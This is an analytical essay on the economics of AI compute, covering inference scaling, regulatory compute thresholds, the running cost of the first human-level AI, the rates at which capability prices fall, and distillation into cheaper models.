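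The result depends only moderately on the exchange rate. At 1 to 1.4, the demonstration comes 3.1 years early instead of 3.6. If training compute grows more slowly, the gap is longer, because each order of magnitude saved would have taken longer to add. At threefold growth a year, the gap is 5.2 years.

The length of the sloping part matters more. Most of the techniques that Villalobos and Atkinson studied could save only about one order of magnitude of training compute on their own. If the curve becomes vertical there, the earliest possible demonstration comes 1.4 years early, at 16 times the running cost, and spending more on inference cannot bring it any earlier. The last row of the table therefore requires several techniques to work well together, or a cheap and reliable checker.

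The curve also changes as new models are released. Ruiloba Portilla found that models released in later half-years generally scored higher with the same number of tokens, and their scores usually peaked at a higher number of tokens. Scores still levelled off in every period. A forecaster should therefore use a recent curve and update it as new models appear.

For some purposes, performance at the expensive end of the curve matters most. In response to Ord's scepticism, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* suggests that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Few buyers would pay $1,000 an hour for a system to do office work, but that price might be trivial for a valuable discovery.

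### Legal thresholds

Some laws use training compute to identify powerful models. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP together with a revenue threshold. Ord argues that inference scaling weakens such rules. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute.

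Those numbers imply an exchange of about 1 to 1.3, close to the GPQA Diamond figure, but it would have to hold over three orders of magnitude of training. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that it would, because scores level off first. Inference is more likely to make up for a smaller gap in training compute. At an exchange of 1 to 1.2, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one at California's threshold by using 16 times as much inference. That might be too expensive for a product with millions of users, but not for somebody who wants help with a few dangerous tasks.

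GPT-5 may have been a real example of a leading model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right and GPT-5 used less, the best model OpenAI had released by August 2025 was below the threshold.

Ord still doesn't recommend abandoning the thresholds. Models with a lot of training can also use extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. Ruiloba Portilla's results support this, since models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. Training compute therefore seems usable as a first filter for which models to examine, as long as regulators don't assume that every model below the threshold is safe.

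The examination can take inference into account. The code of practice for the EU's law requires developers to consider inference when they assess risk, and the law allows regulators to designate a model because of its capabilities. Ord suggests testing models with large inference budgets, though he thinks California's law leaves no room for a capability-based threshold. He also suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to use a lot of inference. He concedes that this would complicate the rules.

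A fixed threshold also becomes less selective as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A speculative forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts one of the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 13 times California's threshold and 130 times the EU's. Regulators could raise the thresholds to keep the number of covered models manageable, but then more models below them could reach dangerous abilities with extra inference.

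## Judging whether the first human-level AI would be too expensive to run widely

The chips that trained the first human-level AI might be able to run 580,000 copies of it if the system gets its ability from training and needs about as much compute as a human brain. They might be able to run only 580 if the developer reached human level early by using 1,000 times as much inference compute on all the system's work.

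### The case that it would be cheap

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no more capable than people could still overpower them through numbers. He assumed a system that takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

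Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run a human-level AI is a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and a hundredth of Cotra's estimate for a trained system. At Cotra's 10^16 FLOP/s, the same compute would run 3 million copies instead of 300 million. But Karnofsky chose his numbers to fit an early arrival, around 2036, and says that Cotra's central estimates would strengthen his point, because they raise training compute by more than running compute.

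The number of copies that can run at the same time also depends on how long the training took:

copies = training compute / (training time × FLOP/s per copy)

Suppose a developer trains a human-level AI with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, about four times the speculative estimate for one of the largest models of 2026. To finish training in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs chips that deliver about 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If each copy of the AI needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the same chips can run about 580,000 copies. If a server that performs 10^16 FLOP/s costs $24 an hour, each copy costs $2.40 an hour, about a twentieth of a $50 wage. Memory would probably slow the chips down. At a tenth of that speed, they could run 58,000 copies at $24 an hour each, still less than the wage.

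A developer that rents its chips has no cluster left to run the model on when training ends, and it may have spent its whole budget. But renting the chips for another 100 days would cost only about as much as the training did. Investors who funded the training without knowing whether the system would work would probably pay that much again once it did.

For language models, the argument doesn't depend on model size. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so the compute used for training can process about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens could process about 90 trillion. That is 3 billion hours of work, or 1.5 million work-years, if each hour takes 30,000 tokens. If each hour takes a million tokens, the top of GPT-5's range on software tasks, the total is 45,000 work-years.

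A developer that does a larger training run can run more copies of the resulting model on its training cluster. Under the Chinchilla law, a developer that uses 100 times as much training compute makes the model about ten times as large, so each copy takes about ten times as much compute to run. If training takes equally long, the cluster is 100 times as powerful and can run about ten times as many copies.

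In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects the resources used for training to be enough to run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the clusters projected for about 2027. On the example cluster, running a million instances at ten times human speed would leave 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s for each human-speed worker. That is far below Carlsmith's figure for the brain, but over 20 times what a model of GPT-5's estimated size needs to process tokens at human thinking speed. His expectation is therefore plausible if such a model is good enough and doesn't need to reason at much greater length than a person.

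### Davidson's 13 orders of magnitude

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built an economic model of how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. With the model's default settings, training a system that can do all of this work takes about 10 trillion times as much compute as running it for a work-year of 250 eight-hour days.

The figure is correct for those settings. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a median training requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and a default running requirement of about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. A work-year has 7.2 million seconds, so running the AI for one work-year takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training takes about 8 × 10^12 times as much, a difference of 12.9 orders of magnitude.

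However, the ratio depends mostly on the assumed training requirement. Davidson also considers a requirement of 10^31 FLOP, which lowers the ratio by five orders of magnitude if the running compute stays the same. The other estimates give ratios that are lower than his default too:

| Assumptions | Training, FLOP | One work-year, FLOP | Work-years per training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's defaults | 10^36 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^12 |
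| Davidson's lower training figure | 10^31 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^7 |
| Karnofsky | 10^30 | 7.2 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^9 |
| The example cluster | 5 × 10^27 | 7.2 × 10^21 | 700,000 |
| The same, with 1,000 times the inference | 5 × 10^27 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 700 |

Davidson's default implies 8 trillion work-years, about a thousand for every person alive. That is more than a real cluster could be expected to provide. Algorithms have improved since 2020, so a developer would need much less than 10^36 FLOP. If those improvements reduced training compute more than running compute, the ratio between the two would also shrink.

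Davidson expects developers to be able to automate all cognitive work sooner by using a huge amount of compute for each AI worker, so he doesn't conclude that the first systems will be cheap. Using that much compute per worker would make the AI workforce smaller than the human one at first.

### The case that it would be expensive

Even before reasoning models existed, people worried about running costs because models were getting larger. Writing 750 words with GPT-3 cost about 6 cents. If the price rose in proportion to the number of parameters, the same text would cost $60 with a model 1,000 times as large, which is about what a good human writer charges.

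That extrapolation used OpenAI's price, which was probably far above the cost of the computation. The larger model would need about 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP to write 750 words, which would cost 23 cents at today's rate of $24 an hour for 10^16 FLOP/s. But its 175 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 117 servers with 1.5 terabytes each, which together cost $2,800 an hour. Writing 750 words would cost as little as 23 cents only if the developer had enough customers to keep all those servers busy.

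Ord's argument concerns test-time compute rather than model size. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives his rule of thumb for how much extra inference is worth:

effective orders of magnitude = those of pre-training + 0.7 × those of inference

With 1,000 times as much inference, a model performs as if its developer had used about 126 times as much pre-training compute (a gain of 2.1 effective orders of magnitude). On the example cluster, each worker then needs 10^18 FLOP/s, so the chips can run about 580 workers instead of 580,000, and each costs $2,400 an hour instead of $2.40.

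The developer could instead wait until it can afford 126 times as much training compute, which would take about three years if the amount it can afford grows fivefold a year. If that training run also took 100 days, the larger cluster could run about 6.5 million copies of the resulting model at $27 an hour each, assuming the Chinchilla law holds. Using extra inference produces a human-level AI sooner, but the developer can at first run only about 1/11,000 as many copies.

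The researcher Lukas Finnveden argues that many mediocre or specialised AIs will come before smart ones. If he is right, an expensive human-level AI has to compete with cheaper AI as well as with people. Suppose a cheap model can do 60 per cent of a $50-an-hour job for almost nothing, and a person does the rest. The employer then pays about $20 for what used to be an hour's work, so the human-level AI is worth using only if it can do the same work for less than $20.

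The ARC puzzles fit this pattern. In December 2024, ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of low-compute entries to its contest scored 81 per cent on a private set of puzzles. The o3 preview scored 75.7 per cent on a similar set at its cheaper setting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest entry on a harder second version of the test solved 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle. The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved 3 per cent at $2.52 a puzzle. The contest entry came several months later and was tested on a different private set, so the comparison is rough. Still, a system built for one kind of task did much better on it than a general model that cost over ten times as much per puzzle.

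### The first price of o3's score

Nobody published a price when the o3 preview scored 87.5 per cent in December 2024. ARC Prize reported that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, and that the expensive setting used roughly 172 times as much compute. Multiplying $17 by 172 gives about $2,900 a puzzle. That estimate was later revised to about ten times as much. ARC Prize's present figure is $4,560, which comes from multiplying 57 million tokens by $80 per million, the price of OpenAI's later model o3-pro.

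The estimates differ by a factor of ten for the same computation, and customers never paid any of these prices. OpenAI had invited ARC Prize to test the preview for a public announcement. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released four months later was a different model, and that OpenAI didn't offer customers as much test-time compute as the preview had used. The released model scored 41 per cent at low effort and 53 per cent at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score.

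So at first only OpenAI could use a system this good at the puzzles. Even if it had been for sale, few people would have had a reason to buy it. Running the system on the 100 puzzles cost about $456,000 by the current estimate, while people would have solved them for about $500. People were also more accurate. Two testers scored 97 and 98 per cent on the test's original private set. Unlike an ordinary customer, OpenAI benefited from demonstrating what its new kind of model could do.

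The DeepSeek model that beat this score nineteen months later cost about 228,000 times less per puzzle. If the price per puzzle had fallen tenfold a year, it would have taken three years just to reach the $5 that a person charged.

Part of this fall is due to how expensive the original result was. The expensive setting cost 175 times as much as the $26 setting and scored 12 percentage points higher. Most of that extra cost disappeared once a better model could get those points without 1,024 samples. Measured from the $26 setting, the price still fell by a factor of 1,300, for a higher score. A human-level AI that depended on brute-force sampling might also become cheaper very quickly once a better model needed fewer samples.

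The cost of solving the puzzles has probably fallen faster than the cost of general ability, though. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a later DeepSeek Flash model that scored 94.5 per cent on the original puzzles in October 2026 but only 5.8 per cent on the newer test with unfamiliar games. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0 and 2.8 per cent, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5 and 97.7 per cent. The cheaper models had caught up on the well-known test but not on the less familiar one, and a human-level worker would regularly meet unfamiliar problems.

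### How far developers will push

OpenAI got a better headline score by using 172 times as much compute as in its cheaper setting. A developer racing to demonstrate human-level AI would have a stronger reason to do something similar. Ord points out that o3's scores on the ARC puzzles kept rising as its compute increased to as much as 10,000 times that of o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model at the time. If each worker needed 10,000 times as much inference compute, the example cluster could run 58 workers. At 580,000 times, it could run only one.

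A product has to be cheaper than that. Fable 5.2 is among the most expensive models to use, but it averaged about $27 per task on Artificial Analysis' tests. Developers could offer settings that cost thousands of dollars per task, but fewer customers would buy them. The first demonstration of human-level AI will therefore probably be very expensive, and the first version offered for general use will probably come later and cost much less. A forecast of the arrival date should specify whether it is for the demonstration or the general release.

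Developers could also use the extra inference during training. In another of Ord's scenarios, a model reasons at great length to produce high-quality examples, and its developer trains a new model on them. The developer pays for that reasoning once, so each later task can be cheap. If most of the extra inference goes into training, there is much less reason to expect the first human-level AI to be expensive to run.

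Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that AI agents use more compute partly because they take on larger tasks, which also cost more when people do them. Rising bills for agents therefore don't by themselves show that developers are relying on expensive inference. A better measure is the agent's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same task.

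The cost rises faster near the limit of a model's ability. In some areas where answers are easy to check, Redwood Research expects that doubling the length of task a model can do might take eight times as much inference. An AI that costs 1 per cent as much as a person on a one-hour task would then cost 64 per cent as much on an eight-hour task and 2.6 times as much on a sixteen-hour task.

Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing longer tasks at the same low share of the human cost. Its charts illustrate the idea with made-up data, so they aren't evidence for it. GPT-5 was about nine times as expensive relative to a person on two-hour tasks as on 45-minute tasks, according to the costs that Ord read from METR's chart. But this describes one model near its limit, and the next model might do two-hour tasks easily. If human-level AI first appears near the limit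 of some model's ability, it will probably be expensive, but a better model could then do the same work cheaply.

### Who would pay for the first copies

At $2.40 an hour for the basic system, a developer can use about 21 times as much inference before the AI costs more than a worker paid $50 an hour. The limit is 50 times as much when the comparison is a software engineer paid $120 an hour. With 1,000 times as much, the AI is worth buying only for work worth more than $2,400 an hour.

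There may be enough of that work to employ 580 copies. Running them continuously would cost about $12 billion a year. OpenAI's heaviest internal users already use $23,000 of AI a day at list prices, or nearly $2,900 an hour over an eight-hour day. This suggests that AI companies would want the first copies for their own research, but the spending covers many agents at once, and outside customers might not pay as much for one human-level worker. The copies could be profitable in AI research, or in fields such as drug discovery or trading, long before they were cheap enough for ordinary office work.

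Ord suggests asking, for each job, whether the first AI that does it better than people costs more or less than the wage. The answer will differ between jobs. Within a job, a developer can also vary the amount of inference, using 1,000 times the normal amount on a hard mathematical problem and the normal amount on a routine one. If 1 per cent of the basic system's compute goes to work that needs 1,000 times as much, the average cost rises about 11-fold, to $26 an hour. The system would then be cheaper overall than a worker paid $50 an hour, although its hardest work would still be expensive.

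### Whether the high cost lasts

Epoch AI accepts that the first system able to do a task may be expensive, but expects the cost to fall quickly. In its example, recreating the web interface of a complex economic model could cost $50,000 when an AI first manages it, $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. That tenfold yearly drop is the fast end of a rough estimate that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At five- to tenfold a year, a human-level AI that starts at $2,400 an hour would match a $50 hourly wage after 1.7 to 2.4 years. If the cost fell threefold a year, it would take 3.5 years.

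Epoch AI also gives reasons the fall in costs might slow. A model may need a minimum number of parameters to work well as a general agent, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. Both problems would matter more for a system meant to do a whole job than for one that solves puzzles.

The number of AI copies may stay small even after the cost of running each one falls to the human wage. The example cluster costs about $1.4 million an hour, which would pay for about 28,000 copies at $50 an hour each. If the cost fell because better software needed less compute, the original chips could run all 28,000. If it fell only because new chips were cheaper, the original chips could still run just 580, and the developer would have to buy more chips to run the rest.

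## Projecting how fast the price of a fixed capability falls

A human-level AI that cost $1,000 an hour at first would match a $50 hourly wage after about 1.2 years if its cost fell 13-fold a year, and after about 2.7 years if it fell threefold a year. Recent studies of the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score support rates in roughly this range. But most of them use short test questions, so a forecaster has to judge how well their results apply to a whole job.

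### From a benchmark score to a yearly rate

To measure the fall, a researcher chooses a score on a benchmark and finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the price, and the slope gives the yearly fall. In March 2025, Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks. One of its series starts from the 33 per cent that GPT-4 scored on GPQA Diamond:

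| Date | Cheapest model at that level | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The first and last prices alone imply a fall by a factor of about 27 a year. Epoch AI's fitted line, which runs from $53 to 8 cents, gives a factor of 40 a year. Across all the benchmarks and scores, Epoch AI found factors ranging from 9 to 900 a year.

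The figure of 900 comes from GPT-4o's score on the same questions. The lowest price for that score fell about 60-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to 12 cents. The drop would reach 900-fold only if prices kept falling at the same pace for a full year, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were too recent to count on. The figure of 9 comes from an easier target, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a test of general knowledge, whose price Epoch AI could track for 19 months.

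The estimated rate also depends on the fitting method. The forum post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) tracks the cost of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks over two years and fits the trend in three ways, treating the errors as lying in the costs, in the dates or in both. The resulting halving times are 2.4, 1.7 and 2.0 months respectively. These small differences compound into yearly cost reductions of 33, 146 and 64 times. On a second set of programming exercises, with a shorter history, the same methods gave reductions ranging from 31 to more than 3,000 times a year.

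### Counting tokens as well as their price

Epoch AI's 2025 rates are for the price per token, which can move in the opposite direction from the cost of a task because reasoning models vary so much in how many tokens they use. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 per cent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The total cost fell roughly threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year, even though each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

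For an affordability estimate, the cost of completing the benchmark is clearly the better measure.

### Estimates of 5 to 13 times a year

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured that cost for three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest prices on the market at the time. They then kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated how fast cost fell for a given score:

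| Benchmark | Yearly fall | 90 per cent interval | Open models only | Open models, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| AIME practice problems | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | too few models | too few models |

The columns for open models help separate the effect of better technology from that of lower profit margins. Anyone with enough chips can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Hardware with the same performance became about 30 per cent cheaper each year. After adjusting for that gain, prices still fell by a factor of about three each year, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms. They define algorithms broadly, to include better training data, distillation and model designs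 such as mixture of experts.

These rates apply to buyers who always choose the best value. Across all the open models in the data, including poor-value ones, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the interval around that estimate includes a rise.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons their rates are lower than most of Epoch AI's from 2025. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they left out the first year or so after GPT-4, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Denain also considers the 2025 estimate poor evidence, partly because it does not account for reasoning models and partly because developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

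Epoch AI has since directly measured the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026) reports that this cost has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year (1/0.53^4). The report covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

A summary of the report, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, gives 16 to 19 times a year for mathematics and 7 to 10 times for games. Its main example is much more dramatic. A 75 per cent score on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a rate of over 80 times a year. (Roodman and Bye call the first model o3, but the date they give is that of the smaller o3-mini.)

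The difference between a factor of 13 a year and Gundlach and colleagues' 5 to 10 is small, given how uncertain the estimates are. The Epoch AI report covers a longer period, ending in 2026, and other benchmarks. The factor of 13 is well inside Gundlach and colleagues' intervals for mathematics and programming, and slightly above their interval for GPQA Diamond.

Both studies found that prices fall fastest for abilities that are new or hard to reach. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7 a year for the lowest. In the Epoch AI data, the price of a given score falls by a factor of 75 a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, shrinking profit margins account for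 part of the early fall in price, and the cost of running the models falls more slowly.

The decline can also be uneven. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Denain found a threefold fall on the same benchmark, but that was for one score. An average rate that is about right over several years can therefore still be badly wrong for the next year.

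### Prices across the whole market

The price of the average model on sale has fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a scale of ability based on 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given ability fell about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval 10 to 59 per cent), or by a factor of about 1.7. It didn't fall between January and July 2026.

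Companies rarely cut the price of a model once it is on sale. When Zhu followed individual models, their prices fell only 7 per cent a year. Almost all the improvement came from new models that were more capable than the old ones but cost about the same. Half of the total fall happened in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

Zhu's rate is lower than Epoch AI's partly because it describes a typical model, while Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score. But even the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of ability fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year, depending on the level. The number of tokens per task probably explains some of the remaining gap. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen. The data had only one token count for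 each model and included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the Epoch AI report.

The 13-fold rate could still be right given Zhu's results, but employers benefit from it only if they keep switching to the cheapest model that can do the job and test each new model on their own work. A company that builds its processes around one model and keeps it for three years would miss nearly all of the price decline.

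### Why the best models can keep getting more expensive

Ord has argued that the shift to inference creates a lasting economic burden. His analysis of METR's chart, which suggested rising hourly costs, fits this view. Denain replied in February 2026 that all the models in that analysis were among the best available when they came out. Comparing them shows how much the newest abilities cost, but not how the cost of an ability changes after it first appears.

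Denain gives several reasons to expect that cost to fall quickly. Better training lets smaller models match older, larger ones, and developers can train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Serving methods are also improving. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model write them one by one.

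Gundlach and colleagues found evidence for both positions in the same data. The cost of achieving a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but the cost of running the best-scoring model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. On GPQA Diamond, performance improved about half as fast when they held cost fixed, so a large part of the progress on that test came with higher spending. Holding cost fixed made much less difference for mathematics and programming.

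These trends are compatible because the best model keeps changing. Suppose the cost of any given ability falls tenfold a year, but each year's best model would cost 30 times as much as the previous year's if both were on sale at the same time. The cost of using the best model then triples every year:

| Level of ability | Cost in year 0 | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in year 0 | $100 | $10 | $1 |
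| Best in year 1 | not available | $300 | $30 |
| Best in year 2 | not available | not available | $900 |

Ord focuses on the first price in each row, which rises from $100 to $900, while Denain focuses on how fast the price falls along a row. Ben Cottier, who worked on Epoch AI's 2025 study, also described in his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* how models do better when more is spent on running them, even as the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls.

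Which trend matters more depends on the buyer. A company that always needs the best model, perhaps for its own AI research, may face rising costs for years. An employer who wants ordinary office work needs a fixed level of ability, so Denain's argument seems more relevant to when human-level AI becomes affordable. Ord's trend still affects that date because it affects the AI's starting cost.

### From a rate to a date

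If the cost falls at a steady rate, the time between arrival and affordability is

years = log(starting cost / wage) / log(annual price fall)

where the annual price fall is the factor by which the cost drops each year. An AI that starts at $1,000 an hour has to become 20 times cheaper to match a $50 wage:

| Annual price fall | Basis | Years to reach the wage |
|---|---|---|
| 13 times | Epoch AI's 2026 average | 1.2 |
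| 10 times | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 1.3 |
| 5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 1.9 |
| 3 times | Algorithmic gains only | 2.7 |
| 1.7 times | Zhu's price per token for a typical model | 5.9 |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the starting cost, so even a large error in that cost moves the date only moderately. An AI that starts at $3,000 an hour instead of $1,000 adds about five months to the wait if the price falls 13-fold a year, eight months if it falls 5-fold, and a year if it falls 3-fold.

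The wait could be shorter if a newly reached ability gets cheaper fastest at first, as Roodman and Bye found. If the price initially falls at a rate of 75 times a year, and that rate slows steadily to 4.7 times a year over two years, the same 20-fold fall takes about ten months instead of 14. But the price includes any premium that the first seller charges, so this estimate is more useful for predicting when the price will reach the wage than when the operating cost will.

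The starting cost should include failed attempts. Human review should be counted separately, because it doesn't get cheaper when tokens do. If checking an hour's worth of work costs $30, the AI's cost has to fall to $20 before the total matches a $50 wage. That 50-fold fall takes 1.5 years if prices fall 13-fold a year, 2.4 years if they fall 5-fold, and 3.6 years if they fall 3-fold. If checking costs $50 or more, no fall in the price of the model is enough.

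### Where a projection can go wrong

Measured rates may be too high because developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. A small model can then match a larger one on the test without matching it at other work. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Microsoft's Phi 4, a small model, sets the final price in 9 of the 21 series. If its scores overstate its general ability, many of the study's rates are too high. The gap between test scores and general ability can be large, as it was for the cheap models that did well on the original ARC puzzles but poorly on the unfamiliar games.

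Zhu tested how much suspect benchmarks affect the estimated yearly fall in price. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the ability scale worked differently for models released in different years, as one would expect if newer models had trained on the questions. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of the models, but under two of Zhu's three statistical methods it cut the yearly fall by more than half on a logarithmic scale. Under the third, the reduction was smaller and might have been due to chance. Nobody has done the same test on Epoch AI's 13-fold rate. If tuning were responsible for half of that rate on a logarithmic scale, the true rate would be about 3.6-fold a year, and the 20-fold fall would take 2.3 years.

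Subsidies could also distort the measured rate. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so prices may be falling partly because the companies charge too little. A growing subsidy makes prices fall faster than costs, while a constant one doesn't affect the measured rate because it lowers the first and last prices by the same proportion. If sellers had gone from charging twice their running costs to charging half of them over three years, a 13-fold yearly fall in price would reflect only an 8-fold yearly fall in cost. Reports of gross margins of 40 to 50 per cent on inference suggest that subsidies of this size aren't common for tokens sold at list price, though the companies may still lose money overall. Chip shortages can instead keep prices up while running costs fall.

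The hardest problem is that most of the evidence comes from short questions, while a job consists largely of long tasks. For real software faults, Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 models, and their interval includes no fall in cost. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses Artificial Analysis' index, in which tasks that take an agent many steps make up about a third of the weight. The cost per task at one level of the index fell 56-fold, from $1.22 in February 2026 to 2.2 cents in August. But a model can reach the same overall score by doing better on the exam questions and worse on the agent tasks, and six months is a short period.

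Costs could fall more slowly or faster on long tasks than on short ones. In the half-life model, an agent that costs $10 an hour and has a two-hour half-life spends about $41,000 for each success on a 16-hour task. If new models are cheaper but no more reliable, the cost of a success falls only as fast as the cost of an attempt. If the half-life doubles to four hours, the cost of a success drops 16-fold, to $2,560, even if an attempt costs the same. A forecast for long tasks therefore needs separate trends for the cost of an attempt and for reliability, and benchmarks of short questions provide good evidence only for the cost of an attempt.

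## Distilling an expensive model into a cheaper one

If a human-level AI cost $2,400 an hour, the example cluster could run only 580 copies of it at once. But in two weeks those copies could attempt about 200,000 hour-long tasks, and the developer could train a much cheaper model on the record of their work. This is called distillation, and the expensive model is the teacher and the cheaper one the student. Distillation from a stronger model can't make human-level AI arrive sooner, because the teacher has to exist first, but it can shorten the wait until that AI is affordable. Measured price trends already include the effect of distillation in recent years, so a forecaster who uses them shouldn't add a further saving for it.

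### Two ways to copy a model

A language model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training compares those probabilities with the single token that came next in the text. In the older form of distillation, the student instead learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities, by minimising

loss = −τ² × Σ p_T × log p_S

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for a token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Each model divides its scores by the temperature, τ, before converting them to probabilities, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If the teacher gives three tokens 90, 9 and 1 per cent, a temperature of 2 makes these about 70, 22 and 7, so the student learns more from how the teacher ranks the unlikely tokens.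 The factor τ² keeps the training adjustments about the same size at any temperature. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, got the best students with τ = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies rarely give to outsiders, but the other method needs only text. The teacher writes out its reasoning on many problems, a program checks the final answers, and the developer discards the attempts that failed. The student then trains on the remaining attempts, called traces, as if they were ordinary text. An agent's trace is longer. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper on distilling agents, describes it as a task followed by the teacher's actions and the result of each one.

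### R1 and s1

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) tested the second method on a large scale. DeepSeek first trained a large model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote about 5.3 million solutions during training, and its score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. After further stages of training produced R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces.

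One student, based on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, scored 72.6 per cent on AIME. DeepSeek also trained the same base model directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0 per cent. For a model of this size, copying a stronger model worked much better than direct reinforcement learning. However, the comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher, and a longer or better reinforcement learning run might have narrowed the gap.

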